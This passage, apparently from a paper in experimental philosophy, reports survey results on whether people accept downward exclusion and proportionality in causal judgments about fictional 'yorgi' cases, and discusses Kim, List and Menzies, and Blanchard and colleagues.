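| Third, arteritis | One | 23.8 | 4.8 | 71.4 |
| Third, arteritis | Two | 16.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 |
| Third, tiny holes | One | 19.0 | 0 | 81.0 |
| Third, tiny holes | Two | 64.0 | 8.0 | 28.0 |

Downward exclusion was more common with two kinds of realizer, but it remained a minority view. Many people accepted that being a yorgi caused the arteritis but denied that it caused the particular tiny holes, so Kim's claim that M can cause M* only by causing P* did not seem intuitive to them.

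These judgments don't settle what causation is, and List and Menzies argue mainly from scientific practice, not intuition. The stories also had only two realizers and described how each one worked. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people might be less willing to count a low-level property as a cause when there are many possible realizers, as there are for a Texas reading. The answers fit proportionality only in part. When there were two kinds of molecule, most participants refused to call the general property a cause of the specific holes, as proportionality predicts. But most also accepted the specific molecules as a cause of the general condition, although the other molecules would have caused it too.
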